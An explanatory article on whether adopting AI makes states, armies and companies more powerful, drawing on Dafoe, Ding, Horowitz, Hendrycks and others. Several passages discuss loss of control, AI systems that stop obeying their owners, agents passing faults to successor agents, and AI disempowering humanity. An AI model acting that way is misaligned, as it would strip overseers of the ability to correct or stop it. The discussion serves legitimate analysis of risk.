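# Does AI strengthen or weaken the groups that adopt it?

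## What it means for a group to gain or lose power by adopting AI

Governments, armies, companies and political movements now use artificial intelligence (AI) in much of their daily work. Most of the leaders who decide on this expect that adopting more capable AI will give their group more power. They reason that better tools let a group do more, and that a group that can do more should get its way more often. Each step of that reasoning can fail, and people who study AI disagree about which steps do. "Group" here means any collective actor that can adopt AI, such as a state, an army, a company, a profession or a political movement.

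### Where people take the assumption for granted

Politicians are the bluntest in claiming that AI brings power, usually when they talk of an "AI race". In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. The next day a reporter asked Donald Trump whether AI companies should slow down or face regulation. Trump answered that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). His government's *AI Action Plan* likewise describes a "race to achieve global dominance" and promises that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and reap broad economic and security benefits. Leaders of smaller powers talk in much the same way. South Korea's president,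 Lee Jae Myung, pledged in November 2026 to mobilise all government resources to put his country among the leaders in AI (IANS, 2026, *Lee vows all-out efforts to lead global AI race*).

It is less clear what the winner of the AI race would gain. Axios noted in *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) that anyone could understand the goals of building a bomb before Hitler and putting a man on the moon, but that nobody has defined the goal for AI as clearly. "Winning" might mean owning the best model, selling the most AI or making the best use of it. Talk of winning the race makes it easy to assume that any of these would bring power in general.

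Company leaders reason similarly, but with more fear. Apotheker (2026), in *CEOs are all in on AI but anxieties remain*, presented a survey of 640 chief executives and 2,360 other leaders by her employer, Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which sells advice on AI. Half of the chief executives believed their jobs depended on getting AI right in 2026. More than half of the other leaders thought the chief executive or the board should resign if a poor AI strategy cost the company market share. Only 6% of companies planned to scale back their AI investment if it failed to deliver that year. When BCG announced the results, it added that Western chief executives were more likely than others to say they invested to avoid falling behind or because they felt pressure, which are different motives from expecting a gain.

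Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, told shareholders in April 2026 that "we will not put our heads in the sand" and warned that institutions that fail to act risk falling behind (Trivedi 2026, *Dimon on AI*). He expected AI to have a huge positive effect on productivity in the long run, but wrote that he could not yet predict the winners and losers (quoted in Constellation Research, *JPMorgan Chase CEO Dimon*). Both statements can be true, because AI could raise productivity overall while some of the groups that adopt it lose power to others.

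Most chief executives surveyed by the accounting firm PwC reported no meaningful revenue gain or cost reduction from AI over the past year, according to the World Economic Forum's *Reinvention in a fragmenting world* (2026). The survey cannot refute the assumption that adopting AI strengthens a company, because fewer than a quarter of the companies had applied it extensively across their core activities. It does show that most leaders who act on this assumption are not relying on results from their own companies.

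Some longer-term forecasts also assume that a group will control the AI it builds. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert views into three camps. The first camp expects the first group to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human performance on nearly all cognitive tasks, to gain a lead large enough to impose its will on every rival. According to the paper, this forecast depends on the builders keeping their system under control. The second camp agrees with the first about how fast AI will advance and how powerful it will become, but it doesn't assume the builders will keep control, and it predicts extinction or permanent powerlessness for all humans, including the builders. The third camp expects AI to take over many human jobs without overturning the political and economic order.

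### Adoption

A group adopts AI when it puts AI to regular use in its work. Talk of a race tends to confuse this with building AI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan distinguishes inventing methods, such as large language models, from building products with them, such as an AI code editor, and both from the slower spread of use. Adoption belongs to the last stage, so a country can lead the world in inventing AI while its schools, courts and factories hardly use it.

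"Adoption" needs a careful definition because practitioners use the word loosely. Senior executives who spoke to INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, used it to mean anything from small efficiency gains to a fundamental change in how their firms work. Management scholars writing on the Journal of Management Studies blog blame some failed projects on managers who think of adoption as buying a product and then underestimate the organisational work that must follow.

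### Power, capability and rivals

A contributor to the magazine Information Age wrote, "AI doesn't make people smarter. It makes people more powerful", and explained that a great salesperson with good AI tools can get extraordinary results. In stricter usage, this is a claim about capability, not power. Capability is what an AI system, or a group using one, can do when it tries.

In *AI takeover and human disempowerment* (2024), the philosopher Adam Bales borrows his definition of power from Joseph Carlsmith, who wrote a report on whether AI systems might seek it. By this definition, power is whatever would be useful to many different agents with many different aims. Money is the clearest example, since it can buy food, lawyers or a factory. Control of a technology with many uses also counts. A group's power, then, is its means of bringing about a wide range of outcomes it wants, including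 ones that others resist.

Suppose a hospital's AI reads scans twice as fast as its doctors did. The hospital has a new capability, but it has more power only if it can turn the hours saved into something useful for other ends, such as a surplus or a stronger bargaining position with insurers. Whether it can do so depends on how it runs its wards and on what insurers and other hospitals do.

Bales also distinguishes two meanings of "power". Power-to is the capacity to undertake a broad range of actions, and power-over is the ability to get other people to do what they otherwise would not. Power-over can be harmless. For example, a basketball coach who decides on training and positions, with the team's consent and for its good, does not disempower the players. Bales calls illegitimate power-over "domination", and in that case one side's gain is by definition the other's loss. But power-to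 can increase for everyone at once, as when a researcher cures cancer and grows rich while her patients grow healthy.

Bales acknowledges that power-to and power over others are hard to separate in practice, since a group with plenty of power-to can use some of it to gain power over others. How a group gathers its means also matters. A new mining technique may leave more metal for everyone, whereas a company that takes the few easy deposits leaves less for the rest. Bales was writing about AI systems that take power from humanity, but these distinctions apply just as well to firms and states.

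Absolute and relative power can move in opposite directions. Relative power is a group's power compared with that of its rivals. If one army's strength rises from 100 to 130 while its only rival's rises from 100 to 150, the first army can do more than before, but it has fallen from parity to about 87% of its rival's strength. These figures are only illustrative, since power has no agreed unit. Bales avoids calling power "zero-sum" partly because adding up gains and losses would require a common measure. Which kind of power matters depends on the group's purpose. Relative power matters to an army, but a hospital that wants to cure patients can mostly ignore it.

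### Whose power

A sentence such as "the company gained power" is ambiguous because the organisation, its leaders, its ordinary members and the AI system itself may fare quite differently. An organisation can grow while the people in it lose their say. For example, a political party might double its budget and its vote after AI agents take over its research, its messaging and the first draft of its programme. Its members, who used to argue over the programme at branch meetings, would now receive a finished text, and its leaders would approve most of the AI's proposals because the last forty worked.

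Bales calls the same thing "disenfranchisement" when it happens to humanity as a whole. He writes that humanity suffers it to the extent that humans lack influence over the shape of civilisation, and that this could happen even if people kept enough resources to live well. The party members are in a similar position, since they are comfortable and on the winning side but have no influence.

Following the philosopher Philip Pettit, he adds that power over people is the ability to control what they do, whether or not anyone exercises it. A leader who could turn the party's AI agents against an internal rival has that power even without using it, and so does an outside supplier who could switch the agents off.

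### What AI can do in late 2026, and who controls it

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out multi-step tasks, choosing the steps and operating other software. BCG (2026) reports that over the past year or so agents have begun to book, code, research and make transactions with less and less supervision. Amadori and colleagues cited measurements by the research group METR showing that the length of task AI could complete alone rose from 30 seconds in March 2023 to 15 minutes in February 2025. By late 2026 agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They still make mistakes, and 60% of the chief executives in Apotheker's survey had slowed their plans for fear of errors and malfunctions.

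An AI system is aligned if it pursues what its users or makers intend. A company that rents its AI is the user but not the maker, and the two may want different things. Developers do not yet have a dependable way to align very capable systems.

Loss of control means that the people responsible for an AI system can no longer correct, restrict or stop it. This is separate from misalignment. Operators may still control a badly aligned system if they notice the fault and can shut it down. They may also lose control of a well-aligned system, though nobody will object until circumstances change and someone wants it to do something else. Loss of control can happen without the system escaping. Amadori and colleagues also describe a gradual route, in which organisations hand over one decision after another because they fear that less hesitant competitors will otherwise outpace them.

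### Four questions, and an invented company

The assumption holds for a group only if four questions come out well:

1. Does the capability of the AI become better performance by the group as a whole?
2. Does better performance become an advantage over rivals?
3. Who in the group commands the gain?
4. Does anyone in the group still command the system?

Marlow Claims, an invented company with invented figures, shows how the answers can differ. Its 100 assessors each write ten damage reports a week, which it sells to insurers for $100 each. It then rents AI agents for $5,000 a week, and the assessors write 30% more reports. If only Marlow had the agents and could sell the extra reports at $100, its surplus would more than triple. But its rivals rent the same agents and also produce more, so the price has to fall to $77 before insurers will buy all the reports. A year later, the agents' supplier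 raises its fee to $9,000 a week.

| Each week | Reports | Price | Revenue | Wages and other costs | AI fee | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1,000 | $100 | $100,000 | $90,000 | $0 | $10,000 |
| Only Marlow adopts | 1,300 | $100 | $130,000 | $90,000 | $5,000 | $35,000 |
| Rivals adopt too | 1,300 | $77 | $100,100 | $90,000 | $5,000 | $5,100 |
| Supplier raises its fee | 1,300 | $77 | $100,100 | $90,000 | $9,000 | $1,100 |

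Marlow's staff produce more with the agents, but its market share has not moved, and most of the gain has gone to the insurers and the supplier. Whether Marlow lost by adopting the agents depends on the comparison. It is $8,900 a week worse off than it was before, but if it had refused them, it would now sell 1,000 reports at $77 each and lose $13,000 a week. Adopting AI can be the best option for every company in a market and still leave them all weaker than before.

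BCG expects fierce competition in retail to pass almost all of the gain from AI on to consumers within a few years. In financial services, it expects shareholders to keep most of the gain for now, because a few large firms dominate and regulation keeps newcomers out. These are a consultancy's projections, but they suggest that whether Marlow keeps its gain depends at least as much on its market as on its software.

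The other two questions can't be answered from the surplus. Marlow's assessors used to decide which claims needed a site visit. Now they work through a queue that the agents arrange, so any gain that remains belongs to the managers who configure the agents. But those managers can no longer check reports against the assessors' notes, as they once did. The agents draw on thousands of past claims and photographs, and no manager has time to retrace their reasoning. If the agents began to undervalue water damage, Marlow would probably not find out until someone sued.

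### Four positions

Writers on AI answer these questions in four main ways. Some hold that adopters gain power, and that the groups that put the most capable AI to work soonest will pull ahead. Others, citing how earlier technologies spread, think the gain depends on how well a group can reorganise itself around AI. A third view is that adopters weaken themselves by losing the skills and the freedom to work without AI. The most pessimistic view is that sufficiently capable AI that nobody controls takes power away from its owner, however much the AI achieves along the way. A single company's experience could support several of these views in turn. It might get nothing from AI for three years while it reorganises, prosper for five, and then find that it can neither check its AI agents nor work without them.

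## The case that adopters gain

Part of the case that adopters gain power rests on what happens to a group that refuses any useful technology, not just AI, while its neighbours adopt it. Allan Dafoe, who now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, developed this argument as an academic in *On Technological Determinism* and discussed it again in a 2025 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours. Some scholars had held that technology merely opens a door and doesn't force anyone to do anything. Dafoe replied that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

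### Selection among groups

Most groups can ignore a new technology until one group uses it to gain more food, money or soldiers. Sooner or later that group outsells, outnumbers or attacks the others, and they must either adopt the technology too or lose their resources to that group. This can happen without anyone intending it. Leaders can also foresee a defeat and adopt the technology in advance, which would explain why governments that face no threat of invasion still worry about falling behind.

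Dafoe's main example is Japan. In his telling, the Tokugawa shoguns gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns, and Japan did without firearms for about two hundred years. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with American steamships, showed what his cannon could do to the shore, and promised to return with more ships. After some fifteen years of upheaval, a new government set out to learn all it could about Western industry. Rob Wiblin, who was interviewing Dafoe, pointed out that the sea had allowed Japan to hold out that long, and that a country on the Asian steppe would have had far less freedom to do so. The pressure to adopt therefore depends on how exposed a group is. A state with nuclear weapons, or a company with a monopoly, can refuse a technology for longer than most.

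Farming put European foragers under the same pressure, and few forager groups survived as distinct peoples. Archaeologists long argued over whether foragers learned to farm from their neighbours or whether farmers moved in and took the land. In *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating*, LaPolice, Williams and Huber (2025) simulated the expansion on a map of Europe. They varied how readily foragers learned farming and how often the two groups had children together, then looked for settings that matched both the dates of early farming sites and the DNA of 618 Neolithic Europeans. In every setting that matched, fewer than one farmer in a thousand converted a forager to farming in any given year, and the two groups hardly ever had children together. Farming advanced about a kilometre a year, mainly because farmers moved into new land.

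When farming reached Denmark, incomers largely replaced the local population there too, according to *100 ancient genomes show repeated population turnovers in Neolithic Denmark*. One man of local forager descent, buried at Dragsholm, had taken up the farmers' diet and customs. Nobody knows how most of the other foragers disappeared. Foragers in Anatolia, by contrast, had adopted farming early, and their descendants settled much of Europe. Measured by population and territory, the early adopters gained enormously.

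Early farmers probably did not live better than foragers. LaPolice and colleagues note that researchers associate the shift to farming with poorer nutrition and more disease, and Dafoe thinks the health and welfare of the median human fell between the agricultural revolution and the industrial one. The decline was not universal, and *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* points to many regions where foragers and farmers differed less in body size, diet and disease. But selection favours groups that last and spread, even if their members are worse off. A village of sickly farmers could push out healthier foragers because it had far more people. The simulations started with foragers at a twentieth of the farmers' population density.

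The argument has another gap, which matters more for AI. It applies to technologies that give power, which historians can identify afterwards by looking at who survived. Nobody can yet do that for AI, and groups have ignored plenty of other inventions without harm. Even proof that adopters displaced the groups that refused would show only that refusing was worse than adopting, not that adopters ended up stronger than they were before anyone had the technology. The invented company Marlow Claims, for example, was no stronger than before once its rivals rented the same agents. People who expect AI to strengthen its owners need reasons specific to AI, and they have several.

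### Copying labour

Population has always limited what a state can do. If it wanted another thousand engineers, it had to raise and teach them, which took two decades. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that AI removes this limit, because a collection of capable agents can rival a skilled workforce, "effectively turning capital into labor". Once one agent can do an engineer's job, a state with enough chips and electricity can run a thousand copies. The three therefore expect a nation's power to depend on how capable its AI is and how many advanced chips it has to run it.

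Earlier machines still needed people to operate them. A tractor multiplies what its driver can do, but the farm needs a driver for every tractor. An AI agent that can do the whole job also does the operator's work.

Agents also work without rest, and often much faster than people. Speed matters most where two sides keep reacting to each other, as in an attack on a computer network, because the faster side may make several moves before the slower one answers.

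These advantages go mainly to whoever owns the model and the chips, and much less to a company that rents its agents, as Marlow does. The reasoning therefore applies much better to great powers and AI developers than to an insurer or a political party.

### AI that improves AI

The largest claims about power depend on AI doing AI research. Amadori and colleagues describe the reasoning of those who expect the first builder of superintelligence to dominate. At some point AI systems do most of the work of improving AI, so the number and skill of human researchers no longer limit progress. If chips or energy become the limit, AI may help there too, for instance by designing faster chips. From then on, in this view, any gap between the leader and the rest can only grow.

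In a hypothetical case, two companies make progress at the same pace, and one is six months ahead. The leader's AI then becomes good enough to speed up its research tenfold. The follower's AI reaches the same point six months later. The follower is still six months behind, but in that time the leader has made as much progress as would once have taken five years. The gap in capability would keep growing after that only if research kept accelerating as the AI improved and the follower couldn't steal or imitate the leader's methods.

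In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote from the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that a lead of "mere months could be decisive", because months might separate roughly human-level AI from substantially superhuman AI. Anthropic went further in a pitch to investors, predicting that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would get too far ahead for anyone to catch up in later cycles. It is too early to judge that prediction, though the leading companies' models are still close in capability in late 2026.

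### Forecasts that brought this closer

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, moved its forecasts of AI progress sharply earlier. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calls an AI a "superhuman AI researcher" if a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on the AI than keep a team of the best humans in the world with no AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest, had previously given such an AI an even chance of arriving before 2029. Now everyone who worked on the update thinks it will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

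The change was abrupt. As recently as August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had barely moved. Earlier in the year, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their scenario with actual events in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace they had predicted, a figure they later revised to about 75%.

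Lifland and colleagues changed their view in November because of a new estimate by METR. METR judged that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to three times that rate. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI sped up progress by about 1.7 times, which is five months ahead of their scenario. At the bottom of METR's range, AI's contribution would be nearer 1.2 times.

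In the example of the two companies, a speed-up of 1.7 times makes a six-month lead worth about ten months of ordinary progress, which is useful but far short of five years. People who hold this position care about the forecasts because they expect the speed-up to grow quickly once AI can replace the researchers altogether. If they are right, a company or country that is slightly ahead in 2027 could gain far more from its lead than anyone has so far.

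### From a lead to a decisive advantage

A lead in AI research is not yet power over other states. The argument for a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder impose its will on all rivals, adds several steps. Superintelligence would design new weapons, and automated factories would build them in huge numbers. Aschenbrenner expected superhuman hacking and billions of drones, and thought that militaries without superintelligence would be "hopelessly outclassed" within years. For Hendrycks and colleagues, superintelligence is a way to speed up all future military innovation, and a nation that alone possessed it might be as overwhelming as the Conquistadors were to the Aztecs. (The Spanish also had many local allies, and smallpox, so their victory overstates what better weapons did by themselves.)

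People who want their own side to win this contest usually think somebody will win it and would prefer the winner to be a democracy. Dario Amodei argued in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that democracies with the best AI might turn their superiority into a durable advantage. He called the optimistic version an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Aschenbrenner imagined that once the United States was clearly going to win, it would offer China a deal. China would accept limits on the spread of superintelligence, and the United States would share the technology's peaceful benefits and leave China's internal affairs alone.

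AI could give one state this kind of command over all the others only if two conditions held. The first is a leap in military capability so sudden that rivals have no time to respond. If the advantage built up over ten years, they could buy or steal comparable AI, build more missiles, form alliances, or strike while they still had the means. The second is the ability to defeat nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power deters attack as long as enough of its weapons would survive a first strike to devastate the attacker, so the leading state would have to find or intercept almost all of those weapons.

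Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of advantage that AI could give a state. A state with "subnuclear dominance" can project power widely and subdue its adversaries, but their nuclear weapons still protect them from complete subjection. A cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed a country's critical infrastructure might be enough to achieve this. A state with a "strategic monopoly" also upsets the nuclear balance, which leaves its rivals at its mercy. They suggest that AI might make the ocean "transparent", so that submarines could no longer hide, or locate every mobile missile launcher on land. It might also help build a missile defence that leaves an adversary unable to strike back. Aschenbrenner suggested that robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile.

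The second condition is very demanding. Suppose a rival has 300 warheads and a surprise attack destroys 95% of them, leaving 15. If missile defences stop 90% of those, one or two still get through, and each can destroy a city. The attacker would have to do better than this and be sure of it in advance, without ever having tried the whole operation. Hendrycks and colleagues say only that AI might achieve such things, and some of the weapons they have in mind are "unknown unknowns" that nobody can yet describe.

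Rivals who see the leap coming also have a strong reason to prevent it. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Because of such cases, Hendrycks and colleagues expect any state that bids for AI dominance to face sabotage, from covert attacks that spoil a training run to missile strikes on data centres. They call this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Although they think a strategic monopoly may be possible, they warn against trying to seize one. They instead recommend adopting AI in more ordinary ways in the economy and the armed forces, which they call a determining factor in national strength.

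A related weakness of Aschenbrenner's proposed deal is that China would have most reason to attack when the United States is clearly going to win. He saw this danger and wrote that he wanted to avoid "last-ditch military attempts" at sabotage. His plan works only if China no longer has the means to respond by the time it discovers that it has lost.

### If AI progress stays bounded

All of this assumes that superintelligence arrives. According to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, many leaders of the top AI companies expect it to because they believe scaling laws will continue to hold, meaning that models will keep improving at a predictable rate as developers give them more data and computing power. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Foreign Affairs, January 2026), Jake Sullivan, a former US national security adviser, and Tal Feldman consider eight possible worlds instead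 of betting on one. The worlds differ in whether AI accelerates towards superintelligence or levels off for a long time, whether breakthroughs are easy or hard to copy, and whether China is really racing for the frontier or plans to imitate others later.

The argument for a decisive advantage fits two of the eight worlds, the ones in which superintelligence arrives and is hard to copy. In those worlds, China's strategy affects how close the contest is. This count doesn't show how probable the two worlds are, and the AI Futures Project would clearly give them more weight than most people do. But a government can't treat the argument as a general reason to adopt AI, because it doesn't fit the other six.

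Sullivan and Feldman call the alternative to superintelligence "bounded and jagged" intelligence. It would have impressive scientific, economic and military uses but would bring no single break with the past. "Jagged" means that a system may be excellent at one task and poor at another that looks just as easy. An agent might do nine-tenths of an engineer's job and still need an engineer for the rest, as a tractor needs a driver. Adopters could still gain a great deal, but no state would gain enough to leave the others helpless.

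### The cost of abstaining

Even bounded progress in AI can hurt a group that refuses to use it. In *The AI Adoption Gap*, Vaintrob (2025) makes this argument about the US federal government. She works at Forethought, an organisation that studies how the world might handle the transition to advanced AI. She worries that the government adopts AI more slowly than the private sector. As AI improves and this gap widens, she argues, the government will be less able to respond to the dangers AI creates, including dangers to human survival, and its democratic institutions will lose legitimacy.

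A government that is slow to adopt AI can lose power to the companies it regulates as well as to foreign rivals. For example, if companies use AI agents to find new gaps in the tax code within hours, while the tax office still takes months to examine a return, the office will collect less tax even with the same staff, budget and legal powers.

The gap may be narrower than it was when Vaintrob wrote. According to Gallup, federal and state employees have taken up AI quickly over two years, although the public sector still lags behind leading private industries. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that adoption had sped up but that a handful of large agencies accounted for most of it. A small regulator may therefore have fallen further behind the firms it oversees even as government-wide figures improve.

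A commenter on *The AI Adoption Gap* objected that adopting faster would make the government more dependent on AI systems. Europe's foragers could not make rules for the farmers, but a government can restrict what companies do with AI, and states can agree to hold back together. The argument tends to leave out this alternative. Abstaining alone may be ruinous even where abstaining together would do each side little harm, and critics of the AI race reply that racing is self-defeating. Vaintrob's argument is strongest where no such agreement is within reach, which is true of most companies and, so far, of the United States and China.

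### If the system does not obey its owner

Amadori and colleagues observed that the expectation of dominance depends on the builders keeping control of their system. Some parts of the wider case hold even if the builders lose control.

By the selection argument, a state can gain from adopting AI even if its government does not. A state whose AI ran its factories and army superbly but no longer took orders from the government would still take markets and territory from its neighbours. Competition might even favour such states, since an AI that never waits for human approval can act sooner. But the government that adopted the AI would not have gained power, just as early farmers were worse off even while their villages spread into new land.

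A government that doesn't adopt AI would still face risks from it. If companies lose control of their AI, officials who know little about the technology will be badly placed to help, and Vaintrob wants the government to be ready for situations like this. Adoption wouldn't necessarily solve the problem, because a ministry that relies on a system it can't direct may be no better able to respond.

A company needs obedience more from copies of an AI agent than from human employees. The copies share the same faults and may all fail in the same circumstances, whereas human engineers differ in temperament, and if one works against the company, a colleague may notice. In AI research, the agents could also pass their faults on to the next generation of agents they build. Research might speed up whether or not the agents do what the company intends, but the company would still need some way to check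 whose purposes the new agents served.

The argument that AI could give a state a decisive advantage depends on the system obeying that state. A system that could disarm every nuclear power could also disarm the state that built it. Rivals would have a motive for sabotage whether or not it obeyed because, as Hendrycks and colleagues point out, a state that loses control of its AI endangers everyone, and one that keeps control threatens the survival of its peers.

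## The case that the gain depends on the organisation

A state that could make thousands of copies of an engineer would still need useful work for them to do. Its managers and generals designed their offices, factories and army units around human workers, and changing these can take much longer than buying AI. People who stress this difficulty accept that AI can strengthen its adopters, but they expect most of the gain to go to the groups that reorganise themselves best, which may not be those that invented the technology or bought it first.

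The political scientist Jeffrey Ding made a historical argument for this view in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025) mentions Microsoft and the former British prime minister Rishi Sunak among those who took notice of the book. Ding concentrates on economic power. He told Jordan Schneider, in *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, that it is the easiest kind to convert into others, such as military strength or a better reputation abroad.

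### Monopolising an industry or spreading a technology

Political scientists have usually explained the rise of great powers by "leading sectors", new industries that grow very fast, such as cotton textiles, steel, chemicals or consumer electronics. According to this theory, a country that pioneers such an industry can keep it largely to itself for a while, and the profits let the country overtake its rivals.

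Ding doubts that a few industries can do this for a whole economy. He looks instead at general-purpose technologies, which many sectors can use and which keep improving for decades. They also depend on other inventions and on changes in how people work. In a steam-powered factory, for example, one central engine drove all the machines through shafts and belts. Electricity made a large difference only when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor. Most owners also had to wait for power stations.

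The two theories differ on timing. If leading sectors matter most, a country should pull ahead soon after a breakthrough, while it still has the new industry to itself. If diffusion (the spread of a technology through the economy) matters most, the breakthrough may take four or five decades to have its full effect. By then the inventor's monopoly has usually ended, and the leading country is the one where ordinary firms in many sectors use the technology well.

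They also imply different policies. A government that wants to monopolise an industry should pay for frontier research, train the best experts and stop secrets from leaking abroad. Spreading a technology instead takes many average engineers who can fit it to a brewery or a railway, and schools and technical associations to train them. Ding calls these institutions "skill infrastructure".

### Three industrial revolutions

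Wellisz (2024) notes in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review of Ding's book, that textiles accounted for only a small part of Britain's growth in productivity and income per head after the cotton boom of the late eighteenth century. Cotton is the usual example of a leading sector because that boom followed the invention of new spinning machines. Ding gives more weight to iron machinery, which spread slowly through the whole economy. He attributes Britain's advantage over France and the Netherlands, which mechanised less effectively, to its many machinists and mechanics who could install and adapt machines, rather than to James Watt. Some of them learned at evening lectures in mechanics' institutes.

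Ding's claim is narrower than the book's title might suggest. He said on a podcast by the think tank ECIPE (2025) that he was trying to explain only how technology contributed to Britain's rise if it was the driving force, not the rise as a whole.

Between about 1870 and 1914 the United States overtook Britain in economic efficiency, while Germany led the world in chemicals. According to the leading-sector theory, Germany should have gained the most from this second industrial revolution. Ding thinks the United States gained more because its manufacturers had learned to use machine tools to make interchangeable parts, first for a few products and then for many others, including sewing machines and bicycles. Although Germany had better research centres, the United States had practical mechanical engineering courses all over the country, many of them at universities that the states had founded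 with grants of federal land.

The third case is a power transition from the United States to Japan that did not happen. In the 1980s Japanese firms took large shares of the markets for consumer electronics and important semiconductor components, and a poll late in the decade found that more Americans worried about Japan than about the Soviet Union. Japan reached about 90% of American productivity and then stalled in the 1990s. Ding points out that Japanese firms outside electronics were slow to adopt computers. Japan had concentrated software engineering training at a few centres of excellence, whereas American universities set up many computer science courses and attracted students from abroad.

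Japan is the most useful of the three cases for choosing between the theories, because they predict different outcomes for it. It shows that a country can dominate several leading sectors and still not overtake its rival. It is weaker evidence that slow computerisation stopped Japan, and Ding himself says that fiscal and monetary policy also played a part. David Kang offered another explanation in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, a set of reviews of Ding's book (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025). He argued that Japan had too few people ever to match the American economy, and that its governments had avoided reforms it needed. Ding replied that the challenge was real, because Japan's economy had reached 71% of the size of America's and 85% of its output per person. His reply addresses Kang's point about population but not the one about reform.

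Three cases can't establish a general rule, so Ding also ran a statistical test on a larger group of countries. He found that countries with better skill infrastructure in software engineering tended to adopt computers more widely. This supports his claim that skills help a technology spread, but doesn't test his claim that this spread makes a country more powerful. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, who also reviewed the book, pointed out that the countries best at spreading a technology do not always become dominant powers.

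They also complained that Ding doesn't specify in advance which schools and associations will work, so a reader may be tempted to call a country's institutions good just because the technology spread there. Ding conceded the omission. He replied that the institutions have changed from one revolution to the next, but in each case they gave more people the engineering knowledge that the new technology required. He judged the United States better placed than China to do this for AI, and thought American policymakers were too preoccupied with stopping inventions from leaking to China.

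### Money and reorganisation

Skills are only part of what a group needs. When Schneider's co-host asked about the willingness to redesign workplaces, Ding agreed that it mattered but said he preferred to study skills, partly because vested interests are hard to measure. Schneider brought up the ironworkers of the 1850s, who had everything they needed to switch to steel but were slow to do it because steel threatened the skills and ranks their security depended on.

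The political scientist Michael Horowitz put this kind of resistance at the centre of a theory about armed forces. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), he explains that a group's adoption capacity has two parts. The group must be able to pay for an innovation, which is harder if the hardware is expensive and has no civilian market to bring the price down. It must also be able to reorganise itself, which is hardest when the innovation changes what its members see as its purpose, or lowers the status of the people who run it, such as fighter pilots in an air force.

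Who gains from an innovation depends on how much it costs and how much reorganisation it requires. Rich, established powers can extend their lead by buying innovations that are expensive but fit easily into existing routines. A younger or less successful army may benefit more from a cheap innovation that requires reorganisation, because its officers have less to lose. Innovations that are cheap and require little reorganisation soon reach everyone and give nobody a lasting advantage.

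The aircraft carrier was expensive and disruptive. Britain's Royal Navy invented it in 1918, but that navy was also the best in the world at using battleships, and its admirals at first wanted carriers mainly to launch aircraft that could spot targets for the battleships' guns. The American and Japanese navies were rising powers with less invested in the battleship. They realised that a carrier could be a mobile airfield whose planes attacked the enemy directly, and this transformed war at sea. Carriers remained hard to adopt even after their best use was known. The Soviet Union tried for decades and failed. By 2018 the Chinese navy had worked on carriers for twenty years and was only beginning to use them competently.

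Horowitz expected AI to differ from the carrier in some ways. He called it an "enabler", closer to electricity or the combustion engine than to a weapon, and considered two ways it might spread. If armies could use much the same AI as shops and banks, companies would spread it around the world and the first army to adopt it would soon lose its advantage. If the most useful military systems needed secret research or very expensive computing, the United States and China would gain more from being early, but would also lose more if they failed to reorganise. He did not say which was more likely, but he warned the United States against ending up like the Royal Navy, which invented the carrier but then used it less well than other navies did.

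Horowitz already saw signs of trouble. Project Maven, an American programme that used AI to analyse drone video, was easy to accept because it threatened no important job. The X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on a carrier without a pilot, might have threatened several, and the American military did not fund it into production. Horowitz was writing about narrow systems that do one task each, which he expected to matter most to armies for the next two decades. Agents that can do many kinds of work arrived much sooner, and they make his question about reorganisation more pressing because they could affect planning, supply and command at once.

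Allan Dafoe's argument about military and economic competition supports the opposite camp. But in *Engines of Power* (2023), which Ding summarises in *Research*, he and Ding use the example of electricity to show that a general-purpose technology changes armies broadly and after a long delay. Much of the effect comes through higher productivity in the civilian economy, so the technology favours armies that can draw on a strong industrial base, which a defence ministry can't create just by placing orders.

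### Why results can get worse first

The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explained in 2021 why the benefits of a general-purpose technology may at first be invisible or even look like losses. They called the pattern the productivity J-curve, because measured productivity dips after adoption and later climbs above its starting point. This happens because a group has to invest in things such as better data, new routines and retrained staff, which accountants and statisticians mostly don't count.

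Marlow Claims, the invented company that sells damage reports, can illustrate this. Its 100 assessors write 1,000 reports a week. Suppose ten of them must spend a year sorting old claims, writing instructions and testing the AI agents' drafts before the agents are of any use. During that year Marlow sells 900 reports a week and pays the same wages, so its measured productivity falls by 10%. But the ten assessors are building a new way of working, much as a construction crew might build a new office. Statisticians would count the office as economic output, but they record no output from the ten assessors.

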